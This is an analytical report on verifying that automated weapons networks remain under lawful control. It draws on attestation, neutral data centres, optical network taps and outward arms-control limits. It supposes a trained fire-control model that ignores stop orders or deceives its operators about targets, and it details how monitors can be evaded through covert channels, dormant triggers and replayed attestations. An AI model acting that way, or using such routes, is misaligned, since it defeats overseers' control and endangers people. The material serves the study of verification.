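# Can rival states verify that an automated weapons system has not been captured?

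## What capture of an automated weapons system means, and what a rival could check

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The US Defense Department has used roughly this definition since 2012. Some air-defence batteries and naval guns have had an autonomous mode for decades, because a missile can arrive before a crew has time to identify it.

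An automated weapon still sits at the bottom of a chain of command. Orders start with a head of government, pass through a ministry and a general staff, and end with the operators who choose the system's mode, load its software and can stop it. All of these people are the system's controllers, meaning that their state's law entitles them to command it. In an army of soldiers, a bad order can fail at every rank because people have to carry it out. Automation removes some of these people, which gives those who remain more control.

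Capture is the loss of lawful control over an automated weapons system. Control can pass to some of its own controllers, to a rival state, or to the system itself, if it acts so that its operators no longer decide what it does. States have domestic reasons to guard against all three. Whether two states that distrust each other could check one another for capture is a harder question.

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each run an automated air-defence network with 400 fire-control computers. Radars send each computer the tracks of aircraft and missiles. The computer sorts hostile tracks from harmless ones, assigns an interceptor and, in automatic mode, fires it. Operators at regional centres set the mode and can shut a battery down. A tells B that its government controls the network and that the network fires only within limits the government has set. B wants to know whether that is true today,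 because A's interceptors can shoot down B's airliners and patrol aircraft. A wants to know the same about B's network.

### The three routes

A faction among A's own controllers may not need to alter anything in the machine. A general with valid codes can give a technically valid order that his government never approved. Something close to this worried people in August 1991, when plotters in Moscow cut off the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. Three men could use the codes that authorised a nuclear strike, one of them the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev. He said soon afterwards that he had changed the codes during the coup and so made all three briefcases useless, according to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button*. The newspaper's own conclusion was less soothing. A second set of codes, further down the chain, actually permitted missiles to fire, which in that sense gave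 military commanders more power than the president. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, made the same point about both superpowers: their military establishments had custody of every code they needed for an all-out attack, whatever the public believed about presidents. (Permissive action links, coded locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working without authorisation from above, are one domestic remedy.)

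A rival state would more likely tamper with the equipment. It could slip altered software into an update, or altered parts into a shipment. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a survey by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check each other's AI, describes the case of chips that the sender has secretly modified to undermine the receiver. B would be the first suspect in such tampering, and if B did it, B would not want it found. B gains from a check only if a third state is the culprit, or if B is innocent and wants A to be able to establish that before A retaliates. The second case matters because victims of cyberattacks often cannot work out who attacked them.

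Operators can lose control to the system itself without anyone plotting it. If the fire-control software includes a trained model, whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer, the system might keep firing after a stop order, or show its operators one target while it engages another. A battery that shoots down an airliner because a radar misread the track has only malfunctioned, and its operators can still prevent the next shot. Capture begins when they can't prevent it, or have no way of knowing that they should. A malfunction and a capture could look identical from B's side of the border for the first few minutes.

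| Who takes control | What A would have to prove | Evidence that could show it | Why B would care |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own controllers | Every order to fire comes from people entitled to give it, acting for A's government | Records of who gave and approved each order; rules that require several people to agree | A faction could attack B to start a war or to win a struggle at home |
| A rival state | All 400 computers contain the software and parts that A's government approved | Comparison of each computer with an approved copy; examination of chips and update records | A third state could turn the network on B, or A could blame B for the tampering |
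| The system itself | The approved software obeys its operators in combat as it did in tests | Tests of behaviour; records of past actions; physical limits on what the system can do | A's leaders could not call off an attack, so a hotline to them would be useless |

An inspector can check the claim about software and parts by comparing them with a reference. Loyalty cannot be inspected this way. Harack and colleagues exclude agreements solely about beliefs or intentions from their survey, because a promise is verifiable, even in theory, only if keeping or breaking it leaves evidence. By that standard, a rival could not verify that a state's generals are loyal, but it could in theory verify a rule that two officers in different cities must approve every switch to automatic mode, although the officers could still conspire. The claim about obedience is hard to check because it concerns how software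 will behave in a war that has not happened. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* judges current techniques for interpreting advanced models inadequate for reliably verifying their inner workings to another party, and adds that many properties of these models are hard to verify even for the people who built them.

### What an inspector can see with and without permission

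Verification is any process one state uses to assess whether another's declaration is true or its promise is kept. The host is the state whose system is examined, and the inspector is the state that examines it. Harack and colleagues call them Prover and Verifier. A and B would each be both host and inspector.

States can do some monitoring without the host's consent, using tools such as satellites, radars and listening stations. This has been called national technical means since the American-Soviet arms treaties of 1972, and for some purposes it is enough. Harack and colleagues point out that the naval treaties of the early twentieth century had no inspectors because nobody thought a state could hide a fleet under construction. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that Washington and Moscow policed some of their nuclear treaties with only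 satellites and, presumably, spies.

Without A's consent, B could photograph A's launchers, record its radar emissions and follow its test firings. B might also notice a change of alert. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, when Russia raises the readiness of its nuclear forces, mobile missiles disperse, submarines leave port and reserve command centres come into operation. A satellite can show that submarines have left port, but it may not be able to show that an underground command centre has started work, and it cannot show which program a fire-control computer is running. Harack and colleagues conclude that monitoring without consent is of limited use for computing in general.

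On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two long-range missiles in a Soviet test. They were launched 40 minutes apart, and the flights looked routine. Nine years later Blair reported, from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, that the first missile had carried the order to launch the second. A radio station near Moscow had sent the order to the first missile, at Kapustin Yar, which relayed it in flight to the second, in a silo in Kazakhstan. The second missile then launched toward Kamchatka. The Americans had good data on both trajectories but none on who, or what, had given the order.

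On-site inspection means sending people to look, with the host's agreement. Under the later American-Soviet treaties, Baker reports, each side declared the number, type and location of its treaty-limited weapons, and the other checked the declarations with satellites and with visits that mostly involved simple measurement. B's inspectors would likewise bring a list of 400 computers and examine some of them. But software, unlike a missile's length, can change overnight once the inspectors have left. A close look at a working defence may also teach an enemy how to beat it (the transparency-security trade-off). Harack and colleagues estimate that five years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable, but rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a "limited" degree.

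### "This is here" and "nothing is hidden here"

A can prove that it has 400 fire-control computers by showing them, but it is far harder to prove that there is no 401st, or that there is no second radio channel through which a faction could command the 400. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, and they note that the established way to prove possession of a nuclear weapon is to detonate one. No single demonstration can prove that something is absent. The same problem arises inside each computer, where A would have to show that computer number 217, for example, contains no dormant instruction that someone could activate.

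The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into bombs, at first concentrated on the facilities that states had declared. Baker writes that this system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, and that Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the rules, chiefly by making it easier to visit suspect sites. Baker counts no known major failure in the strongest system since, which is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because he also counts very few known attempts at serious cheating.

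Even among the declared computers, inspectors would have to test almost all of them to be confident that nobody has altered any. Suppose B's inspectors have a perfect test and may apply it to 20 of the 400 computers, picked at random. If somebody has altered 20 computers, the inspectors have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one, and testing 55 would raise that to 95 per cent. If somebody has altered just one, testing 20 gives a 5 per cent chance of finding it, and a 95 per cent chance requires testing 380. A government that planned to cheat across its whole network would therefore run a real risk of exposure, but a conspirator who wants to shoot down a single airliner needs to alter only one computer, which a sample of 20 would probably miss.

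Harack and colleagues draw three partial answers from existing inspection practice. Inspectors tie the agreement to declared items, so that any undeclared item is itself a violation. They search separately for omissions, using intelligence and tips. They also count something scarce that cheating would consume. For A and B, that might be interceptor missiles, which are bulkier than computers and slower to make. If B could account for all of A's interceptors and establish that only declared computers can fire them, a hidden computer would matter much less. However, the second condition again requires B to prove a negative, in this case that no undeclared computer can fire the interceptors.

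### Perimeter, and why it mattered to Washington who was in the bunker

The missile that relayed the order in 1984 belonged to Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union built so it could retaliate even if a nuclear strike killed its leaders. In Blair's account, the General Staff would activate Perimeter in a crisis by sending part of the missile unlock codes to a radio station. If the station then lost contact with the General Staff and its instruments detected nuclear explosions nearby, it would form a launch order and send it to command rockets up to 600 miles away. These rockets would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, transmitting the order directly to the missiles below and bypassing the local crews.

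Witnesses disagree about how many people stood between the instruments and the launch order. Blair describes a small team present only for mechanical procedures, with the rest automatic. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, records Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, as saying in 1992 that nobody needed to push a button, though the system stayed off except in a crisis. The following year Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, but that the chief of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. An interview about David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, carried by Daily Kos (2009), describes three or four duty officers with a checklist in a concrete globe deep underground. They had the power to launch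 if the switch was on, the lines to the Kremlin and the commanders were dead, and there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes.

The best reading of the documents supports the officers. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, finds that Soviet planners discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but that the idea lacked support among the leadership and the system never operated that way. Somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. More than thirty years after the Soviet Union ended, it is still unknown how much freedom the crew had in that assessment.

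The details of that bunker could decide whether American cities survived a mistake. RAND treats a false indication of attack from Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war, alongside a false alarm in early warning and the escalation of a conventional conflict. A crew that could doubt its instruments protected Americans as well as Russians. Both would have been in danger if the crew had answered to a faction, or if the General Staff had sent the activating codes without the political leadership's approval. Washington had no say in choosing these officers and no way to check on them.

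According to Podvig, the Soviet Union never tried to explain the basic principles of its command procedures to the United States, and an explanation might not have worked, since its 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first met considerable scepticism. One proposal from the 1980s involved telling the adversary whenever the automatic mode was on, presumably to discourage a strike on the leadership. Such a notice would have been a declaration without any evidence that the United States could test.

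### Three different achievements

A check could do several things for A and B, and people who say that verification "works" often don't say which one they mean.

A technical safeguard could prevent capture. For example, a fire-control computer that will not start with unapproved software prevents one kind of tampering, even when no one is monitoring it.

Verification could reveal capture while B still has time to telephone A's leaders, keep its own aircraft away from the border or raise its alert level. The time available depends on the weapon. Nuclear inspectors work with a "break-out time", roughly how long a state would need to build a bomb, and Harack and colleagues note that it affects how often inspections must take place. Automated forces can leave much less time. Korobushin claimed that a launch decision took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every Soviet launch site. If a faction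 already holds valid codes, inspections every three months would detect capture in time only if the faction's preparations were slow and left traces.

The rival could also detect capture afterwards, from records that show which computer fired, on whose order and with which software. This is the least useful of the three, but if A can show B that a mutinous colonel shot down the airliner, B has a reason not to go to war with A. The prospect of exposure may also deter a government that would lose an agreement if caught. It will matter less to a faction that expects to take power within days, and there is no obvious reason it would deter software.

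Assessing any proposed check therefore means asking which route of capture it addresses, and whether it would stop the capture, reveal it while B could still respond, or only show later what had happened.

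## The case that a system can be made to prove what software it runs

Customers of cloud companies already have a mild version of B's problem. A hospital that processes patient records in somebody else's data centre wants evidence that the machines there run the software it chose, but it can't open the chips to check. Chip makers responded with processors that can report what they are and what they run. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that processors, graphics chips and network chips can already show an outsider that they are genuine and have the latest security updates.

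Several groups of researchers want to extend this so that rival states can check each other. Harack and colleagues include it in their survey of possible agreements. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six ways to oversee very large computing projects. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, design a security module for AI chips. All three groups think A could give B evidence that A can't forge and that tells B little beyond the agreed answer. Harack and colleagues reject the common view that digital things are harder to verify than physical ones, because the internet already relies on cryptographic checks between strangers. They also assume, pessimistically, that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover it.

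### How a computer reports on its own software

The basic tool is a fingerprint, or hash, which is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. In practice, the number changes if any part of the file changes. B can hold the fingerprint of A's approved fire-control software without learning what the software contains, because nobody can reconstruct the file from the number.

When computer 217 starts, it first runs instructions that the factory stored in memory that can't be rewritten. The same chip holds a unique secret key that no software can read. Engineers call this protected core the hardware root of trust. Its permanent instructions calculate and store the fingerprint of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the operating system, which does the same for the fire-control program and its trained model. The fingerprints accumulate in a register that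 software can add to but can't rewrite until the machine restarts, so an altered program can't delete the record that it was loaded.

Attestation is a signed statement by the device about this record. B sends computer 217 a random number. The chip combines it with the stored fingerprints, signs the result with its secret key and sends it back. Only the holder of the key can produce that signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. B then compares the fingerprints with the approved ones. Without the random number, A could replay an answer recorded before it changed the software. Many computers also have secure boot, which can prevent a substitution rather than only reveal it, because the chip does not start any program that lacks an approved signature.

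A single attestation describes the software that started on one occasion, so B would want to request attestations often (each request is a "ping"). If B pings every ten minutes, and A has to restart the computer to change its software, B will see a wrong fingerprint or a missed reply within about ten minutes of a change. A power cut would also cause a missed reply. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a program that is already running may leave the start-up record intact, so B could still receive correct replies after some kinds of tampering.

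B would also learn from regular replies how many of A's computers are switched on, which A would rather keep secret in a crisis. For a similar stream of reports from weapons, Harack and colleagues suggest sending the reports in daily or weekly bundles and combining the fingerprints from many devices into one number that hides how many devices there are. With a daily bundle, B might learn of a substitution a day late.

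In the working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Oxford Hardware AI Governance Lab, proposes a different kind of ping that relies on timing. B fills a machine's memory with random data until no space remains, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. The machine can answer in time only if it holds the data, because main memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, faster than any disk, and a reply from another machine can take measurably longer. Filling the memory also erases any hidden program. Cankaya estimates that the process would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a large group of AI chips and hours for their disks, and A could not use the machines during that time. B would also usually need a probe close to the memory. For an air-defence computer, the process seems better suited to annual maintenance than to a ten-minute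 check.

Confidential computing adds to attestation by keeping a program and its data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read them during use. The chip still attests which program is inside. A could then put a secret model into the protected area, B could put in secret test questions, and only the score would come out. Lawfare reports a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which the participants inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from several organisations. It also reports that Nvidia's recent Hopper and Blackwell chips support confidential computing. The demonstration shows that the exchange works between willing organisations, but not that the protection would survive an attack by a foreign intelligence service. Harack and colleagues list resistance to extremely sophisticated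 attacks among the questions that need research.

### A data centre that both sides have checked

If either state houses the confidential chip, that state's engineers have years to attack it, so A would worry about its model if the chip were in B's building. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre that the two states build, maintain and guard together, used only to run checks on data that neither may see.

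A's own data centres would keep working as usual, but they would send B a fingerprint of each piece of data and code as they used it. Later, B would pick some of these fingerprints, and A would send the underlying data, encrypted, to the neutral site. The computers there would decrypt the data, check that it matches the fingerprints, and run B's tests. B would receive only the result. A couldn't prepare cleaner data for the inspection because it would already have sent the fingerprints.

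Both sides would watch the neutral site continuously, perhaps with cameras, electricity meters, microphones and vibration sensors, to catch anyone tampering with the machines. Harack and colleagues admit that it is "not yet fully clear" that anyone can build such a site. But they estimate that a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable, to a politically workable standard, in about a year, and that a more robust system covering more computing would take one to three years of intense effort.

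Petrie and colleagues would instead build the trusted third party into every machine. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a sealed enclosure containing an AI chip and a second, simpler processor, called the guarantee processor, through which all the chip's data must pass. The guarantee processor can sign statements about what the AI chip has done. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, it erases the signing key, so the device can no longer produce credible signed statements. It could also blow microscopic fuses that destroy the chip. Owners could choose to have the processor enforce rules as well, set either by the owner alone or by a vote among a group of states. The processor might have to install an update every three months or so, or else block the chip from working.

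The design would be fully open so that every state's engineers could examine it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is technically feasible, though they expect early versions to be less secure and limited to simpler rules.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network cables between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, programmes for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. They think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so a cheating government would have to defeat all six at once. They found a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified, but many of these answers are still theoretical. They expect that states could get around the technical layers until research advances considerably.

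The study covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A's 400 fire-control computers are far below that scale, so these layers could at most help B check how A trained a large model before installing it.

### Computer 217, from first test to re-inspection

Harack and colleagues divide the life of an AI-enabled weapon into three stages: development of the model, its pairing with a device, and use. Data-centre methods can cover the first stage. For the second, they describe a procedure they consider the least speculative of several. For computer 217, it would work roughly as follows.

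A submits its model to the neutral data centre. B runs its tests without seeing the model, and A doesn't see the test questions. If the results satisfy both sides, they record the model's fingerprint. (Whether passing a test makes a model trustworthy is a separate problem.)

Next, A's technicians bring computer 217 to a workshop that both states have inspected. B's observers watch the model being loaded and confirm that its fingerprint is the agreed one. The computer then encrypts the model with a key that exists only inside that computer. A needs the encryption because B's troops might one day overrun the weapons battery or collect the wreckage, and a readable model would show them how to evade the system. Harack and colleagues suggest a key from a physically unclonable function, a circuit that turns microscopic differences between chips into a number that no other chip would produce. A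 battery-powered circuit might add protection by erasing the key if the computer is damaged or loses power. Both states also record the fingerprint of the encrypted model.

Months later, B's inspectors ask computer 217 for that second fingerprint. If it matches, they know the computer holds the model the two sides tested, without having learned anything about how the model works. Harack and colleagues think inspectors would probably need physical access to the device, at a neutral site. Ideally, they could also check a damaged computer after a battle.

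The procedure would not detect it if A loaded a different model in March and restored the approved one before the inspectors arrived in June. Harack and colleagues mention a further mechanism that would help, a ledger inside the hardware that records every model the machine has loaded.

| Step | What exists in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model in secret | Confidential computing on commercial chips, and demonstrations between willing partners | A test site that rival states would trust with military models |
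| Fingerprint the model | Routine on any computer | Nothing |
| Load it while both sides watch | Long experience of inspectors at missile sites | A workshop where observers learn nothing else about the weapon |
| Encrypt it with the device's own key | Chips with keys built in | A weapons computer that protects its key from A's engineers and from B's soldiers |
| Check it again later | Attestation in data centres | An equivalent for weapons, including a record of what they loaded between inspections |

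Harack and colleagues do not know of anyone who has built the hardware or the facilities for the whole procedure. They call its feasibility very uncertain, and their optimistic estimate is that it would take several years of focused work.

They also describe two more speculative alternatives. The first would let the weapon's chip run a model only under a licence tied to that model and that chip, but reliable licensing systems for chips didn't exist when they wrote. The second would bind a model to a device permanently, so the model could run nowhere else and the device could run nothing else. This would solve the software-update problem (A can change a weapon's software after the inspectors leave) by forbidding updates. But armed forces update their software often, and a network that couldn't learn to recognise a new type of missile would lose much of its value.

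### Why weapons get a worse verdict than data centres

Harack and colleagues estimate what can be verified today and what could be verified in five years. Rules on computing in data centres go from "no" to "yes", systems to detect and respond to AI emergencies from "no" to "maybe", and rules on AI-enabled weapons only from "very limited" to "limited". These are expert judgements from July 2025, and the five-year estimates depend on governments deciding to pay for the work. The gap between data centres and weapons is still informative, because the researchers are optimistic about the technology.

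The main obstacle with weapons is political. The transparency-security trade-off applies to almost every detail of their design, so a state has a reason to refuse nearly every kind of inspection. Harack and colleagues think it is possible in theory to check a weapon without revealing its design, but they describe such checks as speculative.

Weapons are also physically harder to verify than data centres. Guards from both countries can surround a data centre because it stays in one place, but a mobile battery moves to hide, and a drone may come down in enemy territory. Running B's checks on the weapon itself would use computing power that the weapon needs for its work, and would give A possession of B's tests. An automatic penalty, such as a chip that slows down when it detects a violation, might be unacceptable to any army. A drone or submarine on a months-long mission may not have room to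 store a complete record of its actions.

Petrie and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They argue that a flexHEG inside a drone could in principle attest to the limits that the drone's software places on its behaviour. They call this use "more speculative" than the others because it is very difficult to ensure that soldiers can't replace the chip with an ordinary one once a war begins.

A's network would be easier to verify if A moved all decisions to three guarded data centres and reduced the 400 computers at the batteries to relays. The two states could then use the methods that Harack and colleagues expect to work within five years. B might not need to know where the data centres are. Harack and colleagues discuss building data centres into shipping containers, which inspectors could check before the army moved them to a secret location, though they describe the idea as understudied.

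This arrangement would weaken A's defence, because the batteries would depend on communication links that B could jam, and three halls are easier to destroy than 400 computers. B would still need evidence that the launchers accept commands only from the three halls. If A's engineers left a working fire-control program in one of the relays, inspecting the halls would not reveal it. The arrangement is better suited to military software that needs a data centre anyway, such as programs that analyse intelligence or help a general staff plan, than to a battery with seconds to react.

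### Splitting the light instead of trusting the chip

Every method described so far, except the timed memory test and the human layers, relies on chips or sensors that both sides trust. That trust may be hard to establish, because nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. In 2026 several researchers proposed doing without it. Cankaya's draft recommends that the field largely give up on building a complex processor that two rivals both trust.

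*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed design. Data leave a data centre as pulses of light in glass fibres. A passive splitter divides the light into two copies and contains no programmable electronics. All traffic in and out of the data centre passes through a gateway, where a device that B trusts calculates fingerprints of the traffic and sends them to B. A second splitter on that outgoing fibre gives A a copy of everything B receives. A calculates the same fingerprints on its own equipment, so it can see at once if B's device sends anything else. Each side relies on its own processors and on the way glass splits light. The draft suggests that if either side suspects a splitter, it could remove the part and examine it in a laboratory.

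A could still hide messages in details that the fingerprints don't cover. Every internet packet includes some numbers that the sender can choose freely, and the gaps between packets can carry a code. So the gateway overwrites those numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. The replacement numbers must be random, but neither side would let the other choose them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them.

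B can later pick any fingerprint and demand the data behind it. A sends the stored data to a secure room, where each side's machines repeat the computation and check that it gives the recorded output. According to Cankaya's draft, 300 random checks without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the computations were false, and 3,000 checks lower that limit to 0.1 per cent, however large the data centre. Random checks would probably miss one unlawful engagement among millions of routine calculations. After an airliner crash, though, B could request the records for the relevant minutes instead of sampling.

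Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much data A could still smuggle out. AI models give slightly different results from run to run, so the auditors have to tolerate small discrepancies, and A could encode data in them. In a data centre with 200,000 AI chips working at full capacity, this leak could reach about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes each run exactly repeatable would prevent most of it. A could also fake hardware failures and encode about 1,000 bits a day in their timing. Cankaya and colleagues think it is probably futile to try to stop all leaks, and they accept a very small one because the results of a secret AI project are far too large to send through it.

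A weapon is different in this respect, because an order to fire can be a few bits long. Someone could also send the order into the data centre to activate a dormant instruction in the software, and the design does not limit hidden incoming messages. The design was meant to catch undeclared computing, so a state that wanted to use it against capture would need to add controls on incoming messages.

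The method fails if communication can bypass the gateway. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) stresses that network taps have to intercept all or almost all communication. Cankaya's draft names radio signals and power lines as the hidden channels with the most capacity, and recommends jamming the radio signals and filtering the power lines. That is practical in a server hall, but an air-defence battery is full of radio equipment that has to work, which is another reason to try the method in A's computing halls first.

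Most of the parts are already on sale. Factories make optical splitters in volume, and Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that stock exchanges use programmable network taps that keep up with very fast links. When the design appeared in April 2026, nobody had built the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues had run a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre is more than 2,000 times faster, at 100 gigabits per second. They expected a small team of engineers to need a few months for a hardware demonstration, and they called for specialists to attack the design.

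A simpler mechanism, limiting the speed of connections between chips, has got further. Training a model across many chips requires them to exchange data very quickly, while a finished model can run with slower connections. A speed limit could therefore let A use an approved model while preventing it from training a new one on the same machines. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits did separate the two activities. It also cites a 2026 prototype by the engineering firm Amodo that uses a programmable network card to restrict the connection speed of a tray of chips. Such limits would make secret retraining in an inspected hall harder, but they would not stop A from bringing in a model it had trained elsewhere.

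*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a second design from 2026, in which the inspector picks an output at random and the host must show that a permitted computation would have predicted it. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the output can contain. The design also doesn't require either side to trust the other's hardware.

### Which captures attestation would catch

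Attestation can detect a capture carried out by altering software, but it can't identify who was responsible. The fingerprint of computer 217 changes in the same way whether a foreign agency slips altered software into an update or one of A's own colonels has an engineer load it. Frequent pings could show B the change in time to keep its aircraft away, and secure boot could stop the altered program from starting. Past replies could also help an innocent B clear itself of suspicion of tampering after an accidental shooting.

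If the trained model itself stops obeying its operators, attestation shows only that it is the same model the two sides tested, because its fingerprint has not changed.

The method fails completely against a commander who misuses valid authority. If a general with valid codes orders the network into automatic mode, all 400 computers continue to return the right fingerprints while they fire on B's aircraft. The researchers' best reply is that approved software can contain rules, such as requiring two officers to approve automatic mode. Attestation then lets B confirm that computer 217 runs that version, so a lone general can't remove the rule unnoticed. A head of government could still order both officers to comply.

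Records could help afterwards. Harack and colleagues discuss a proposal in which weapons log what they do and send out fingerprints of the logs at the time, so that a state can reveal the contents months or years later but can't rewrite them. They think this needs only some changes to how military data flow, not speculative technology, although checking the logs against the law without exposing secrets would be extremely hard. In the general's case, the log would contain a valid code from an authorised terminal, and B would still have to rely on A's government to say whether it had approved the order.

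## The case for checking outward limits and human orders instead of software

Some arms-control specialists would have B check what it can see or measure from outside, such as how far A's interceptors can fly, and ask for evidence that a person ordered each launch, instead of inspecting A's fire-control computer. They doubt that any general staff would let a rival examine its weapon software, however well the method hid the details. Even Harack and colleagues expect political resistance to detailed rules on weapons.

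Outward measurement has a good record in arms control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American-Soviet treaty that banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and trained experts on either side could check the readings against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, find no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour by an AI system before it happens.

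### The software-update problem

Altmann (2024), a physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, concludes in *Verification Is Possible* that confirming in advance that an armed drone can't attack by itself is "virtually impossible". The same aircraft can attack on command from a remote operator or from its own computer, and only the control software differs. Armed forces would regard an inspection of that software as far too intrusive. Even if they allowed one and it found nothing wrong, the owner could upload a different version soon afterwards.

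Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that a state needs years to build an enrichment plant but can change a weapon's software as soon as inspectors leave. They called intrusive inspection a weak option until somebody solves this problem, and they mentioned two possible solutions. Devices on the weapon could alert inspectors to every change (frequent attestation is one version), or the manufacturer could fix the permitted code permanently in a chip.

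An alarm for every software change could itself be dangerous. Suppose that during a crisis that could lead to war, A discovers that its radars misidentify a new decoy as a bomber, and corrects the software on all 400 computers overnight. B receives 400 alarms and can't tell whether A has repaired the software or someone has captured it. Permanent code would avoid the alarms, but A couldn't correct the error.

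Frequent updates are becoming normal. According to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a think-tank paper, Ukraine's defence minister confirmed in March 2026 that his country trains targeting models on battlefield data inside Delta, its command system. A model that learns from the current fighting may change soon after an inspection. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* lists validating updates sent by radio among the difficulties facing lawyers who review their own side's autonomous weapons, and a foreign inspector would have less access than those lawyers do.

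### Range, payload and other things that change slowly

Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating features that are easy to observe and hard to alter, such as size, weight, endurance and payload. A treaty to prevent swarms of small drones that hunt people would ban all small armed drones, including those that a soldier steers, because an inspector can see that a drone is armed but not what software aims it. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, although governments were really worried about the nuclear warheads.

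A and B could agree that batteries near their border will hold only interceptors with a range of 40 kilometres and will stay at least 50 kilometres from it. B could estimate the range from the missile's size and test flights, and watch the batteries by satellite. As long as A's batteries stayed in place, their interceptors could not reach an airliner on B's side, whoever or whatever controlled the network. Such a limit reduces what any captor can do without B needing to know who is in charge, though it doesn't prevent capture.

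The arrangement leaves A with a strip 10 kilometres wide that these batteries can't defend. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control has mostly succeeded with weapons that are not especially valuable, and a state's main air defence is very valuable. A faction could also drive the batteries forward, though B might see them move.

They also propose rules for behaviour that other states can observe, such as how an armed uncrewed ship must act near other vessels. These rules have the same update problem, because new software can change the behaviour. Some uses of AI, including in nuclear command, would produce no behaviour that a rival could observe.

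Altmann thinks a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would have been easiest to verify, because inspectors can see bomb bays and the attachment points under a wing. He considers it too late for a ban because around 40 countries own armed drones. Kallenborn (2025) reports in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that Ukraine and Russia had each built and fielded more than a million drones by March 2025.

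### Separating the AI from the trigger

Mittelsteadt (2021) argues in *AI Verification* that inspectors need to examine only a few of a weapon's subsystems. He divides the weapon into verification zones, which the owner opens to inspectors, and quarantine zones, which stay secret. Inspectors assume that the quarantine zones contain AI. In computer 217, the radar software, the trained model and the operating system would be in quarantine, while the part that sends the firing signal to the launcher would be open.

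A checkpoint sits between the two. It is a short program that every instruction must pass through. It could let the model send the coordinates of a target but block any command to fire unless the command comes from the operator's console. B's inspectors would read this program and trace the path of the firing command, without needing to understand the model. A could go further and leave out any physical connection between the model and the firing circuit.

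This checkpoint comes closest of all the outward checks to preventing capture by the system itself, since a model acting against orders would have no route to the launcher. But secret software in the console could fake an operator's button press, so the console would have to be open too. Automatic mode is a bigger problem, because A bought the network partly to stop missiles that arrive before a person can react. Any exception for automatic fire gives the model a route to the launcher. Mittelsteadt also expects that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide this way, so states would have to introduce the design gradually in new ones.

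States that reject even this much software inspection could let inspectors look for AI chips, processors that do many simple calculations at once. A subsystem with no such chip and no link to one would probably not be under AI control. Mittelsteadt calls this method blunt and suggests it as a first pass. He relied on a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that specialised chips would soon dominate AI systems, and he warned that ordinary processors might be enough for small drones.

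Finding an AI chip also proves little. As Kallenborn points out, a drone may carry one to process images while a human still chooses the targets. A's computers would probably contain fast parallel chips anyway, to process radar signals. In an air-defence network, it is more useful to know what the chip is connected to, so inspectors would again need to examine the checkpoint.

Mittelsteadt adds several ways to detect changes made after an inspection. Fingerprinting the code is the most mature. Another is scrambling the code so that inspectors can store and compare it without understanding it, but the American defence research agency DARPA estimated that experts could undo the best scrambling of the time in about a day. The most unusual proposal uses the faint radio waves that any computer emits. A sensor fixed to the computer would record the normal pattern and report departures from it.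 In DARPA-funded research, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time.

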